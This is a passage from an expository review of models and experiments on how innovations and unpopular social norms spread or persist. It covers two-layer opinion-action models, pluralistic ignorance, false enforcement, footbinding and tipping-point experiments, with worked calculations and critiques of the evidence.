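With 2,000 people, the boundary would be about 0.0003, and with 20,000 about 0.00003. In a large town, one innovator could therefore turn average opinion only if people almost completely ignored what others do. Even at μ = 0, the number of rounds needed for the innovator's opinion to reach everyone grows in proportion to n.

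If the number of innovators grows in proportion to the population, the boundary does not change. When innovators are few and scattered, the boundary is about two thirds of their share of the population, so 5% of committed supporters would raise it to about 0.03. One person out of 200 is half a percent, so the simulations are better evidence about a committed minority of that size than about a lone innovator in a whole society.

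The calculation also suggests why high commitment lets the innovation succeed at values of μ up to 0.007. When average opinion is neutral, the innovator's contacts still have an opinion of about +0.33, and they don't turn against the innovation until μ reaches about 0.01. If they are committed enough, they adopt the innovation, and other people then see some actions that favour it.

### Other assumptions behind the results

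All the ordinary people in the simulations have the same commitment, and the condition on λ is misleading when commitments differ. If one of the innovator's contacts had eight contacts and a commitment of 0.45, that person would adopt under best response even if everyone else's commitment were 0.1. Whether anyone followed would depend on who that person's contacts were. The average commitment in a population therefore does not determine whether an innovation can begin to spread.

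The position of the first adopters in the network also matters. Lorenzetti and colleagues found a clear boundary between success and failure in small-world networks, and it became sharper as the population grew from 500 to 1,000 and 1,500. They found no comparable boundary in scale-free networks, which they explain by the result depending on whether the first adopters happen to include a hub, and usually they don't. The threshold of 0.10 in Zino and colleagues' scale-free networks is probably low largely because the innovator is at a hub. Lorenzetti and colleagues' simulations do not test the 1/n calculation, because they don't model opinions separately and they start with 10% of the population on the new norm, whatever the population size.

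Zino and colleagues chose α = 0.5 and β = 20 to represent a moderate advantage and people who usually choose the option with the highest payoff. They report that the main patterns also appear with other values that fit this description, although the exact thresholds change. None of the parameters comes from data about a real population. Ye and colleagues, who include all three of the model's original developers, call calibration a major challenge for this kind of work and warn that a model fitted to one kind of behaviour may not apply to another. Researchers can ask people in a survey whether they favour an innovation, but it is much harder to measure whether they give other people's actions a weight of 0.002 or 0.006.

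The length of the runs also affects the results. Zino and colleagues call an unpopular norm metastable if it lasts for a whole run, about 800 revisions per person. That is 15 years if people reconsider a habit once a week, or a little over two if they do so every day. Longer runs would give more populations time to shift, which would lower the estimated thresholds. Even if no population shifted in 100 runs, the chance of a shift in one run could be as high as 3%.

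Zino and colleagues point to Iowa farmers, who came to favour hybrid corn some years before most of them planted it. This fits a paradigm shift, in which opinion changes before behaviour. But a farmer gains from better seed even if no neighbour plants it, so the case does not test the part of the model about matching other people. Their example of a popular disadvantageous norm is foot-binding in China, which lasted for centuries and disappeared quickly in the twentieth. They argue that it lasted partly because people formed their opinions by watching what others did. That is plausible, but the simulations cannot show that it was a cause.

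### Adopted but disliked

The fourth combination, in which people adopt the innovation but most still dislike it, never appeared in Zino and colleagues' simulations. It can't be a lasting state in their model.

Once everyone has adopted the innovation, opinions can settle only when everyone fully supports it. If μ is above zero, the person with the least favourable opinion has contacts whose opinions are at least as favourable and sees only +1 actions, so their opinion rises unless it is already +1. If μ is zero, the innovator's influence has the same effect. Opinion can lag behind action for a while, and Zino and colleagues found that average action often overtakes average opinion soon after the tipping point.

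The model produces this result because it gives nobody except the innovator a lasting reason to like or dislike anything, so each person's opinion always ends up following the people around them. In reality, an option can be widely used even when people don't want it, as when Sweden switched by law to driving on the right after voters had rejected the idea.

Song, Cvetkovic and Su (2025), in *Why Do Opinions and Actions Diverge?*, built a model in which this outcome does occur. Opinions and actions in the model both run from 0 to 1, so people can go part of the way towards the innovation. Opinions are private, and people learn about others only from their actions. Each person ignores any action too far from their own opinion (bounded confidence). When choosing an action, people compromise between their own opinion and the group's average action.

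In one simulation, 60 of the 300 people were innovators whose opinion and action were always 1. The other 240 started with opinions between 0 and 0.5. They paid attention only to actions within 0.05 to 0.1 of their own opinion, and gave that opinion a weight of 0.1 to 0.2 when they acted. Their actions rose to between 0.6 and 0.75, while most of their opinions stayed between 0 and 0.5.

The figures can be checked by hand. Let A be the average action of the ordinary people. The group's average action is then 0.2 + 0.8A, because a fifth of the group always takes the action 1. If ordinary people give a weight of 0.15 to an average opinion of 0.25, then

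A = 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.85 × (0.2 + 0.8A),

which gives A = 0.65. An action of 0.65 is too far from an opinion of 0.25 to change it, so the gap lasts.

Song and colleagues call this the enforcement of an unpopular norm. Here people follow and dislike the new option, unlike in the two-layer model's unpopular norm. Their model gives neither option an advantage, so it does not show that people would keep disliking an innovation that was better for them. When they raised the weight people gave to their own opinion to between 0.7 and 0.8, ordinary people mostly stayed where they had started. When they also widened the range of actions people noticed to between 0.25 and 0.3, everyone ended at 1 in both opinion and action.

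### When two innovations always coexist

*On a Coupled Adoption-Opinion Framework for Competing Innovations* (Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues, 2026) models two new technologies that compete for the same people. In this model, neither a monopoly nor a state where some people hold out can last.

The model groups people into communities. Each person has not yet adopted either of two technologies, uses one of them, or has become dissatisfied with one. People who have not adopted either are more likely to take up a technology if many people around them use it and their community thinks well of it. Users of a technology become dissatisfied at a fixed rate that represents its quality. Dissatisfied people can move to the other technology, and do so faster if their community favours it. Each community's opinion of a technology depends on its original opinion, other communities' opinions and how many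 people use the technology.

Once everyone has tried something, people move round a circle. They use the first technology, become dissatisfied, use the second, become dissatisfied with that, and return to the first. For the numbers to stay constant, as many people must leave the first technology in each period as leave the second. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the rates of dissatisfaction and a₁ and a₂ the shares of users, this means

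δ₁a₁ = δ₂a₂.

If 10% of the first technology's users and 5% of the second's become dissatisfied in each period, the second has twice as many users in the long run, regardless of how quickly each gained its first users.

Opinions affect how many people use either technology, but not the ratio between them. Suppose dissatisfied people move on at a rate of 10% per period, and the two rates of dissatisfaction are the same as before. Then 20% of people use the first technology, 40% use the second, and 40% are between the two. If a campaign for both technologies doubles the rate at which people move on, the shares of users become 25% and 50%. The better technology, the second, gains ten percentage points and the first gains five, although the campaign promoted both equally.

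In Alutto and colleagues' simulations with 50 communities, a technology with strong marketing and poor quality took an early lead and then lost it to a better rival, even when the rival entered the market 100 periods later. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, where nobody can switch, an early lead can instead decide the outcome permanently.

The assumptions explain the difference. In Alutto and colleagues' model, some users always become dissatisfied, and their only alternative is the other technology. They lose nothing by switching, even if all their contacts use the technology they are leaving. These rules build in coexistence, much as the rules of a coordination game build in lock-in.

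Alutto and colleagues give mobile phone providers, car-sharing services and streaming platforms as examples. Their model suits these fairly well, because a customer can usually change provider without asking anyone else to do the same. It suits messaging programs less well, unless people can use several at once or send messages between them. They proved that there is exactly one equilibrium in which people use the technologies, but they did not prove that a population always reaches it.

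## Unpopular norms and their rival explanations

The two-layer model is one explanation for unpopular norms, and social scientists have proposed at least three others. Anyone who wants to end such a norm needs to know which explanation applies, because a remedy for one cause may not work on another.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Suppose ten colleagues all wear suits to work and all would rather not. Wearing suits is then an unpopular norm, whatever the colleagues believe about each other or tell each other. If each wrongly thinks the others like suits, the office also has pluralistic ignorance. If they tell each other they like suits, that is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating a preference other than one's real one. If they come to like suits, although something else would be better for all of them, wearing suits has become a popular disadvantageous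 norm.

| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Unpopular norm | Most people do one thing and privately prefer another |
| Popular disadvantageous norm | Most people do, and prefer, something worse for them than the alternative |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most people are wrong about what others privately think |
| Preference falsification | People say something other than what they privately think |

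Pluralistic ignorance is about beliefs, so it can exist without an unpopular norm. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) cite research in which white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. They also quote a 1948 description of the extreme case, in which "no one believes, but everyone thinks that everyone believes".

### Coordination with correct beliefs

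The simplest explanation is lock-in, which doesn't require anyone to be mistaken or to lie. Nobody gains by switching first, even if everyone knows that everyone would prefer the alternative.

The two-layer model needs only this. People in it hear their contacts' opinions directly and without error, and their payoffs don't depend on what they believe others think. A full supporter of the innovation gains nothing from learning that all their contacts support it too, because only the contacts' actions count towards matching.

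So an unpopular norm doesn't require false beliefs, but the model doesn't establish that any real norm lasts for this reason. There is some laboratory support. In *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021), players chose between acting on their own preference and conforming to the majority. Over time, the minority's preference became the majority's, but some people in the new majority still followed the old norm.

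If this explanation is right, the norm ends when enough people move together, or when the innovation improves enough that fewer people have to move first. Publishing an opinion poll would not affect people who respond only to what their contacts are doing now. But real people also look ahead, so a widely read poll could make them expect their friends to leave WhatsApp, even if they already know those friends dislike it.

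### Pluralistic ignorance

Under pluralistic ignorance, people follow a norm they dislike because they think others approve of it. This differs from herd behaviour, in which people copy others because they think the others know better. A diner who picks the full restaurant over the empty one is following a herd. A student who drinks to avoid seeming odd to classmates, who are drinking for the same reason, is an example of pluralistic ignorance.

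The best-known evidence comes from Princeton University in the early 1990s, where heavy drinking was part of student life. In four studies by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, students rated their own comfort with drinking on campus and that of the average student. In every study, they rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. In one study, they also rated themselves as less comfortable than their friends.

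In a random sample, these answers can't all be right, because the average student's comfort with drinking is the average of what students feel. Either most students overestimate that average, or students understated their own comfort when a researcher asked.

In one study, Prentice and Miller telephoned 25 female and 25 male second-year students in September and again in December, and asked them to rate their own comfort and the average student's from 0 to 10. In September, both sexes rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. By December, the men's own attitudes had moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's had not changed. If everyone had reacted like the men, heavy drinking would have been on its way to becoming a popular norm. But a difference between two groups of 25 is weak evidence about men and women in general.

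These studies measured beliefs but didn't test whether the beliefs caused the drinking. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) noted that many studies had found that young people who think their friends drink a lot drink more themselves, but few had addressed causality directly. They also pointed out that peer influence alone cannot explain why students drink heavily, since peers could just as easily encourage moderation.

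### Simulating the Princeton students

Aghbolagh and colleagues reproduced the pattern with their 2022 model, in which each person chooses an action and an opinion together. They simulated 25 women and 25 men, drew the starting values from the means and standard deviations in the September survey, and gave neither action an advantage. Heavy drinking is coded as +1, so a positive opinion favours the norm. On average, each person saw the actions of about five others and shared opinions with about two.

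The men and the women differed in two parameters. Men gave more weight to actions (a = 0.6, against 0.2 for women), and women were more attached to their initial opinions (0.8, against 0.3 for men). The weight of opinions was b = 0.4 for everyone. If γ is a person's attachment to their initial opinion u, Y is the average opinion of their contacts and x is their own action, their new opinion is

y = (1 − a)[(1 − γ)Y + γu] + ax.

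Putting in the chosen values gives the weight of each influence.

| Influence on a person's new opinion | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Their own current drinking | 60% | 20% |
| Their opinion in September | 12% | 64% |
| Their friends' opinions | 28% | 16% |

The difference between the sexes follows almost directly from these weights. Suppose everyone drinks heavily and starts with an opinion of −0.2, and half of each person's friends are men. Opinions then settle at about 0.69 for men and 0.14 for women. In the simulation too, the men's average opinion moved close to the norm, while the women's stayed well below it.

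Aghbolagh and colleagues chose these values to fit Prentice and Miller's remarks that men react to feeling deviant by conforming and face more pressure to be comfortable with alcohol. They report that small changes to the values do not alter the pattern. But the model assumes both the gap between opinion and behaviour and the different reactions to it, so its match with the survey is little evidence of why students drank against their own wishes.

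The simulation also provides little evidence about pluralistic ignorance, because the people in it have no beliefs about what others think. They hear their friends' real opinions. A population with no false beliefs can show the same change in attitudes between September and December as the Princeton students, so that change can't be used as evidence that false beliefs caused it.

If pluralistic ignorance sustains a norm, accurate information about what others think should end it quickly. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, a whole town admires an emperor's non-existent clothes until a child laughs. Field experiments can test whether correcting false beliefs works in practice.

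### Preference falsification under pressure

People may also support a norm in public because they fear what will happen if they don't. According to Centola and colleagues, Kuran partly explained apparent support for communism in the Soviet Union this way. People feared that their neighbours would denounce them, but the neighbours were also pretending to be enthusiastic out of fear.

Kuran also explained why such a system can collapse with little warning. Suppose ten people all privately oppose a government. One speaks out whatever happens. Two would speak out if two others already had, and the remaining seven need three, four, and so on up to nine others. One dissenter is not enough for anybody else, so nine people stay silent. Now suppose one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person speaks out, and the two dissenters are enough for the other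 person who needed two. That makes three, which is enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have spoken.

Nobody's opposition to the government changed, but the share of people openly dissenting rose from one in ten to everyone. The arithmetic is the same as for adoption thresholds, but these thresholds come from fear of punishment, whereas those in the coordination game come from the benefit of matching. Fear also explains the silence here, while in the model by Wang, Cianfanelli and colleagues, supporters of a new norm stop speaking up because they are tired.

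There is good evidence that people misreport what they think even under mild pressure. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, participants said which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) recount in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that 32% of the answers in these trials were wrong, and 74% of participants gave at least one wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes. Centola and colleagues add that the conformity disappeared when participants could answer anonymously.

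The explanation is harder to test on a whole society. People have reason to hide their opposition before a regime falls and, afterwards, to exaggerate how long they had opposed it. Interviews after a revolution are therefore poor evidence of what people thought before it.

If fear sustains the norm, telling people that their neighbours secretly agree with them isn't enough while the police still arrest dissenters. The penalty has to fall, or so many people have to speak out at once that punishing them all becomes impractical.

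### Why people might enforce a norm they dislike

Fear of punishment explains why people comply with an unpopular norm, but not who would punish violators when hardly anyone likes the norm. Centola and colleagues suggest that people who comply against their will also pressure others to comply, in order to look sincere.

Sincere supporters of a norm often distrust people who merely go along with it. In 2009, University of California employees still had to sign an oath stating that they took it "freely, without any mental reservation". People also tend to overestimate how easily others can see their real views. A colleague who secretly hates suits may worry that it shows, and mocking someone in jeans is an easy way to seem sincere. Centola and colleagues use the term false enforcement for enforcing a norm one privately rejects.

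Their model has 1,000 people on a grid whose edges join up, so everyone has eight neighbours. Fewer than 1% are true believers in a new norm, and everyone else is a disbeliever. At first, people act on their own beliefs and nobody pressures anyone. The coordination game starts from the opposite situation, with everyone already following the unpopular norm.

Each person has a level of conviction S. It is 1 for believers, who always comply, and a random number between 0 and 0.38 for disbelievers. Net pressure is the share of a person's neighbours who push for the norm, minus the share who push against it. People revise one at a time, according to three rules:

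- A disbeliever complies when net pressure is greater than S.
- A disbeliever who complies also enforces the norm when net pressure is greater than S + 0.125. The extra 0.125 is the cost of enforcing.
- Someone who is acting on their real belief enforces that belief when S, multiplied by the share of neighbours who act against it, is greater than 0.125.

The first two rules give the following results for a person with eight neighbours.

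| Neighbours enforcing the norm, minus those opposing it | Disbelievers who comply | Disbelievers who also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | None |
| 2 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% |

Three believers side by side can therefore start a cascade. They see people around them breaking the norm and begin to enforce it. A disbeliever next to all three almost certainly complies and has a two-in-three chance of enforcing the norm too, which adds to the pressure on the next people along. Once everyone complies, the believers have no reason to keep enforcing it, and the norm would survive even if they left.

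### Why the cascade needs small neighbourhoods

When everyone could see everyone else, the same five believers failed to trigger widespread enforcement. They made up only 0.5% of the population of 1,000, and nobody falsely enforces a norm until net pressure exceeds 12.5%. Universal enforcement is also an equilibrium in that population, because nobody wants to be the only deviant, but five believers are too few to bring it about. Five believers scattered at random over the grid also failed.

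Adding believers did not always increase compliance. Believers enforce the norm only when they see enough deviance, so when a very large number are scattered through the population, most see nothing to correct and pockets of dissent survive. Under some conditions, five clustered believers achieved nearly universal compliance where 500 scattered ones did not. Adding an equal number of equally determined opponents did not stop the cascades.

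Centola and colleagues then replaced some of the links between neighbours with links to random people. Replacing up to 1% of them made little difference. Above that level cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10% they did not occur. On the grid, two people two steps apart in a straight line share three neighbours, which is enough to pass enforcement on. With random links they might share only one, which is never enough. An unpopular norm in this model spreads by complex contagion, as a slightly better innovation does, so the long-distance links that slow the innovation also protect people from the norm.

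The norm could also collapse when people started to believe in it. In one version, disbelievers who had enforced the norm for long enough became sincere supporters and stopped enforcing it because they no longer had anything to hide. That reduced the pressure on others, and in the run Centola and colleagues show, two thirds of the population eventually abandoned the norm. The weak-willed disbelievers who had made the first cascade possible were now believers, so a second one could not start.

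This result depends on the converts having weak convictions and rarely enforcing the norm. If they were as zealous as the original believers, they would keep pressuring anyone who deviated.

The model also assumes that neighbours never confide in each other. Centola and colleagues cite James Kitts, who studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives and found that people judged their group's real support for its dietary rules more accurately where close friendships were common, because friends admitted breaking the rules. In such a group, close local ties would make false enforcement less likely.

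### Testing false enforcement with wine and nonsense

Willer and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and C held that wine with vinegar added. Each student believed they were in a group of six linked by computer, but the researchers had simulated the other five. Four of the simulated people gave A high marks, B low marks and C something in between. After the student rated the wines, the fifth dissented by giving A and B the same mark.

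Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 rated B below A, 13 rated them equal and 11 rated B above A. The students then graded each other's tasting ability. Half thought the group would see their grades, and half thought the grades were private. Among those who had rated B below A, students who graded in public gave the dissenter lower grades than they gave the rest of the group, while those who graded in private gave the dissenter higher ones.

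That is the pattern that false enforcement predicts, but the experiment was small. The 27 students were also not all pretending, because both cups held the same wine and some people would prefer A by chance, just as 11 preferred B despite the group. Perhaps only about 16 were following the group, and they were split between the public and private conditions.

The second experiment replaced the wine with an unintelligible essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as a hoax and that the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Sixteen students who rated it privately gave it an average mark between C and D. Another 60, who rated it after four simulated admirers, gave it about a B minus. Those who praised the essay then marked down a lone critic when their grades were public, but not when the grades were private.

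In the third experiment, 45 students read about a person who had praised the same essay in a group discussion. The students guessed that the person's private rating of the essay was 7.7 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic of the essay a low grade, and 6.3 if the person had graded everyone equally. Enforcing the group's view therefore made the person look more sincere.

False enforcement seems to require some doubt about what is true. In a pilot with 18 people, the simulated group praised the wine with vinegar in it, and participants didn't go along. The participants were also strangers and faced no consequences for criticising somebody.

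*Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2017) raises a more serious objection. Willer and colleagues asked everyone to grade the others, so giving the critic a good grade would have looked like agreement with the critic. In everyday life, people can usually say nothing, and an observer may wonder why someone went out of their way to attack a deviant. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan tested this in online experiments about students discussing alcohol on campus. Enforcers aroused suspicion when people had a reason to fake commitment and nobody had asked the enforcer for an opinion. When somebody had asked, enforcing the norm looked sincere.

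In the model, people always enforce the norm on their own initiative. If doing so makes them look like impostors, they have less reason to do it, and the cascade may never start. The experiments are better evidence for settings that require people to judge each other, such as disciplinary hearings and political purges. Even there, enforcers can draw suspicion. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan note that during China's Cultural Revolution, people often suspected the loudest accusers of protecting themselves.

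### Footbinding

In footbinding, mothers in China bound young girls' feet so tightly that the bones deformed. Sidney Gamble found that in Ting county, south of Beijing, about 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did.

Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market, a coordination game among families who might marry into each other. Parents believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband, so no family wanted to stop alone, even if all of them would have preferred to stop together. Reformers founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Within such an association, natural feet no longer hurt a girl's marriage prospects.

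Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed about 1,800 elderly women in rural China and came to a different conclusion. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting still so they could spin, weave and do other handwork that their families used or sold, and that families stopped binding when factory goods made this work worthless. In a 2018 statistical study, Melissa Brown and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips also connected footbinding with the value of daughters' work.

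If the economic account fully explains footbinding, the practice was not a case of lock-in. Families would have gained from it whatever their neighbours did, and would have continued it even if nobody cared about a bride's feet. Parents could still have hated doing it, as people hate many kinds of necessary work.

The two accounts can also be combined. Let p be the share of families in the marriage market who have given up binding, and let h be the value of the handwork a family would lose by giving it up, measured in the same units as the other payoffs. A family then stops when

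(1 + α)p > 1 − p + h, or p > (1 + h)/(2 + α).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 80% when h = 1. When h is 1.5 or more, a family keeps binding even if everyone else has stopped. If h falls to zero, the threshold drops to 40%. Cheap factory cloth could therefore have made change possible without causing it, and the associations could then have supplied the first 40% of families to stop.

A fast collapse fits either account, so the Ting county figures don't show which is right. A better test would compare places where cheap cloth arrived long before the first association with places where the associations came first. If villages that exchanged brides stopped binding at the same time, even though their textile trades declined at different times, that would favour Mackie's account.

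There is less evidence for the other explanations. Pluralistic ignorance would require parents to have overestimated how much other parents approved of binding, and preference falsification would require them to have praised it against their real opinion. False enforcement would require women who privately doubted the practice to have mocked families that gave it up. Willer and colleagues cite Mackie's work on infibulation, a form of female genital cutting that Mackie compared with footbinding, as a case in which people publicly support what they privately question. But nobody surveyed Chinese parents' private opinions while footbinding was at its height.

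### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ on what people believe and who pressures whom, so we cannot tell them apart by counting how many people follow a norm. The next table lists what we would expect to observe under each explanation.

| Observation | Coordination with correct beliefs | Pluralistic ignorance | Preference falsification | False enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
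| People's guesses about others' private opinions | Accurate | Too favourable to the norm | Accurate or not | Too favourable to the norm |
| Behaviour when nobody can see it | Same as in public | Often breaks the norm | Often breaks the norm | Often breaks the norm |
| Reaction to one open dissenter | Few follow, and nobody needs to punish | Others soon join in | Punishment, or silence from people who fear it | Criticism from people who privately agree |
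| Effect of a trusted, anonymous poll | Small, unless people expect others to act on it | Large | Small while the penalty remains | Enforcers look less sincere |

Private behaviour is the easiest of these to interpret. A person who uses WhatsApp because their friends do has no reason to use something else when nobody is watching. By contrast, Centola and colleagues describe a religious community, studied in 1932, whose members publicly supported rules against gambling, smoking and drinking but broke them at home. If they had followed the rules in order to do the same as others, they would have followed them at home too. We cannot tell from their behaviour whether they misjudged their neighbours or feared them.

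To find out which explanation applies, a researcher would need to ask the same people in private what they think, what they believe others think, and what they expect would happen to someone who openly broke the rule. The last question distinguishes fear of the consequences from a mistaken belief about what others think. The researcher could then record who criticises an actual dissenter and compare this with the critics' private answers. If the critics are mostly sincere supporters, false enforcement isn't needed to explain the pressure.

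If people abandon a norm after a poll reveals that most others dislike it, they may have been wrong about others' opinions (pluralistic ignorance), or they may have known those opinions all along and only now expect others to act on them (coordination with correct beliefs). Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking people, before and after the poll, what they think others prefer and what they think others will do. Both answers should change under pluralistic ignorance, but only the second should change under coordination with correct beliefs.

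## Laboratory tests of tipping and of stuck norms

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and record every choice, so they can see whether people follow best response, how they depart from it, and how many people it takes to change a group's convention.

### Departures from best response

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, studied the mistakes people make when they play coordination games on networks. About 96% of choices were best responses. People deviated less often when they stood to lose more by it, as the logit rule predicts. This result doesn't fit the rival rule, under which people err with the same small probability however much they lose.

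Modellers need to know how often people adopt an innovation when none of their contacts have, because the time it takes to spread depends on that rate. People lose the most by trying an innovation when they would be the first among their contacts. If people deviate less often when they have more to lose, the rate could be well below the average deviation rate of 4%, and an innovation would need a much larger advantage to avoid stalling.

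Deviations showed little sign of clustering in time or among neighbours, which supports the models' assumption that people err independently. But some people deviated more than others, and the rate also varied with their past earnings, as if they were learning by trial and error. A logit rule with the same β for everyone captures neither pattern.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had a large population play a coordination game in which two groups preferred different conventions. People again mostly followed best response. How often they deviated depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from deviating, whereas under the logit rule it depends only on the difference between the two. Under the logit rule, a higher mismatch cost c therefore makes people less likely to be the first to try an innovation. Under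 the pattern Lim and Neary found, a higher c would not affect that likelihood, although it would still raise the adoption threshold. Deviations also became rarer over time. If that holds outside the laboratory, an innovation that has not caught on early becomes less likely to do so by chance as time passes.

β is not a fixed trait of a person either. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinated more often when the payoffs in their games came from a narrower range. They explain this by limited mental capacity, which people can use more precisely when the possible payoffs vary less. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise. A β estimated in one experiment may therefore be wrong for another with different payoffs.

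### Clusters make less difference than expected

In Young's simulations, innovations spread quickly through small cliques. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, compared people on a highly clustered network with people on a random one. Based on their own simulations, they expected the clustered groups to reach the better outcome more often, but this did not happen. The participants had not simply followed best response, and the simulations matched the experiment once the simulated players used the same rule as the participants.

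*Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports a similar result. Among inexperienced players, the shape of the network did not affect the chance of reaching the better-paying convention. Experienced players reached it even though the other convention was risk dominant. Players' reactions to deviations did not support the idea that mistakes favour the risk-dominant option, but that idea concerns the very long run, and no laboratory session lasts long enough to test it fully.

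### Inertia and trend-seeking

Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, looked for inertia, a preference for one's current choice, and trend-seeking, a preference for whichever option is gaining users. The basic game leaves out both.

Researchers recruited 180 people online and divided them into 20 groups, though only 148 played. Bots brought each group up to 12. The participants played members of a company board who had to agree unanimously on which of two products to invest in. After each round, they saw what share of the group had backed each product. As soon as all the humans backed the same product, between two and four bots switched to the other and stayed with it.

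Each participant received £3.50. A group that reached agreement also shared a reward that started at £12 and fell by 25p a round. Each person's share depended on how many rounds they had spent on the winning product. A group that had not agreed after 24 rounds received no reward.

In 16 of the 20 groups, everyone eventually moved to the bots' product, and in 15 of these the change was sudden. Three of those groups first kept the old product for several rounds. Other things being equal, people were 36 percentage points more likely to choose an option if they had chosen it in the round before, and 31 points more likely if everyone else had just switched to it.

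About two thirds of the players hardly ever switched. Ye and colleagues classed 85 people as explorers, who would try the alternative while few others used it, and 53 as non-explorers, who mostly waited for a majority. They then added inertia and trend-seeking to the coordination game. Let p be the share of others who use the alternative and Δ the change in that share since the last round. A person on the status quo gains

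b(2p − 1) − k + rΔ

by switching, where b is the weight of coordination, k of inertia and r of the trend. The estimates were b = 0.48, k = 0.10 and r = 0.42 for explorers, and b = 0.42, k = 0.42 and r = 0.16 for non-explorers, with β = 7.8 for both.

When half of the others use the alternative, an explorer switches with a probability of 31% if that share is steady and 51% if it was a quarter in the previous round. For a non-explorer, the probabilities are 4% and 5%. Without a trend, a non-explorer gains nothing by switching even when everyone else has switched, because 0.42 − 0.42 = 0.

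A coordination game without these two terms could not reproduce both group and individual behaviour. With β fitted to the data, a simulated population of 200 never left the status quo, although a quarter of its members were committed to the alternative and half of the rest were explorers. Ye and colleagues could make the group shift by lowering the non-explorers' β, but then the simulated people switched back and forth much more than the real players had.

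The reward scheme weakens this evidence in two ways. First, it pays people to be consistent, because they earn more the longer they have backed the winner, and to join a growing majority, because that brings agreement sooner. Some of the measured inertia and trend-seeking may therefore be a sensible response to the rules. Second, the bots never switched, so a group that stayed with its first product could not earn any of the reward. In the coordination game, by contrast, people who stay with the status quo keep earning 1 from each other. The 16 groups that switched are thus poor evidence that a small minority can overturn a convention that still works for everyone else.

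### A committed quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested a convention that still worked. They put 194 people into ten online groups, each with 20 to 30 members counting the researchers' confederates. In each round, the computer paired people at random, showed them a picture of a face and asked them to name it. Partners gained 10 cents each if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents each if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. People saw only their partner's answer.

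Each group soon settled on a name. The confederates then all began using a different name and never stopped. Neither name was better, so α was 0.

In five groups, the confederates made up 21% of the members or less, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name in each group. With 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% did so. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

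A quarter of the group was enough to tip it, even though the adoption threshold is one half when α = 0. Centola and colleagues attribute this to people judging from a small sample. In their model, a person uses the name they have heard most often in their last 12 turns as listener, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of the participants' choices. If a quarter of the group says "Mary", a person hears it three times in 12 on average, but about one time in 70 they hear it seven times or more and switch. Other people then hear "Mary" from them too.

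A short calculation shows where this process runs away. Let C be the committed share of the group and x the share of everyone who uses the new name. Let G(x) be the chance that the new name makes up more than half of 12 names heard at random, counting an even split as half a chance. The new name stops spreading when

x = C + (1 − C)G(x).

With a committed minority of C = 24.1%, switching stops after only about 8% of the uncommitted people have switched. At 24.2%, it continues until nearly everyone has switched. In Centola and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 people, the tipping point also falls between these two values.

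### Why there is no single critical percentage

The figure of about 24% comes from assuming a memory of 12 and two equally good options, and it changes if either assumption does. The next table shows the same calculation for other cases. In its last three rows, people see everyone's choices and follow the logit rule instead of relying on a limited memory. The error rate is again the chance of adopting when nobody else has.

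| What people go by | Value of matching on the new option, compared with the old | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 names heard | Equal | 11% |
| Last 12 names heard | Equal | 24% |
| Last 100 names heard | Equal | About 40% |
| Last 12 names heard | Half | 43% |
| Last 12 names heard | One and a half times | 14% |
| Last 12 names heard | Twice | Just under 10% |
| Everyone's choices, no mistakes | Equal | Just over 50% |
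| Everyone's choices, 1% error rate | Equal | 19% |
| Everyone's choices, 5% error rate | Equal | 8% |

The rows for memories of 4 and 100, and the row for an option worth twice as much, agree with Centola and colleagues' simulations. Centola and colleagues also write that a minority could overturn a convention people preferred with "only marginally larger group sizes". That is hard to reconcile with the table's figure of 43% for a new option worth half as much as the old one.

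The payoffs therefore determine the adoption threshold, but the number of committed people a group needs also depends on how much of the group people can see and how often they err. The network matters too, though only slightly in the simulations of random networks, where the committed share needed fell a little when people had few contacts but stayed above 20%. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, a committed minority above 25% always succeeded fairly quickly, and one below 19% did not succeed within 50,000 rounds. Between these values, the outcome depended on how many of the other people were explorers.

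In Centola and colleagues' model, any committed minority eventually wins because its members never change their minds, but a small one takes too long to matter. Even a minority of 25% to 30% may need more than 45 rounds, the average length of the experiment, to win over a population of 1,000.

The experiment doesn't locate the tipping point exactly, because no group had a committed share between 21% and 25%, and there were only five groups on each side of that gap. Centola and colleagues state that they do not expect 25% to be a universal value. Their university's Annenberg School for Communication announced the result as *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, although the experiment tested only whether groups of two dozen strangers would adopt a new name for a face.

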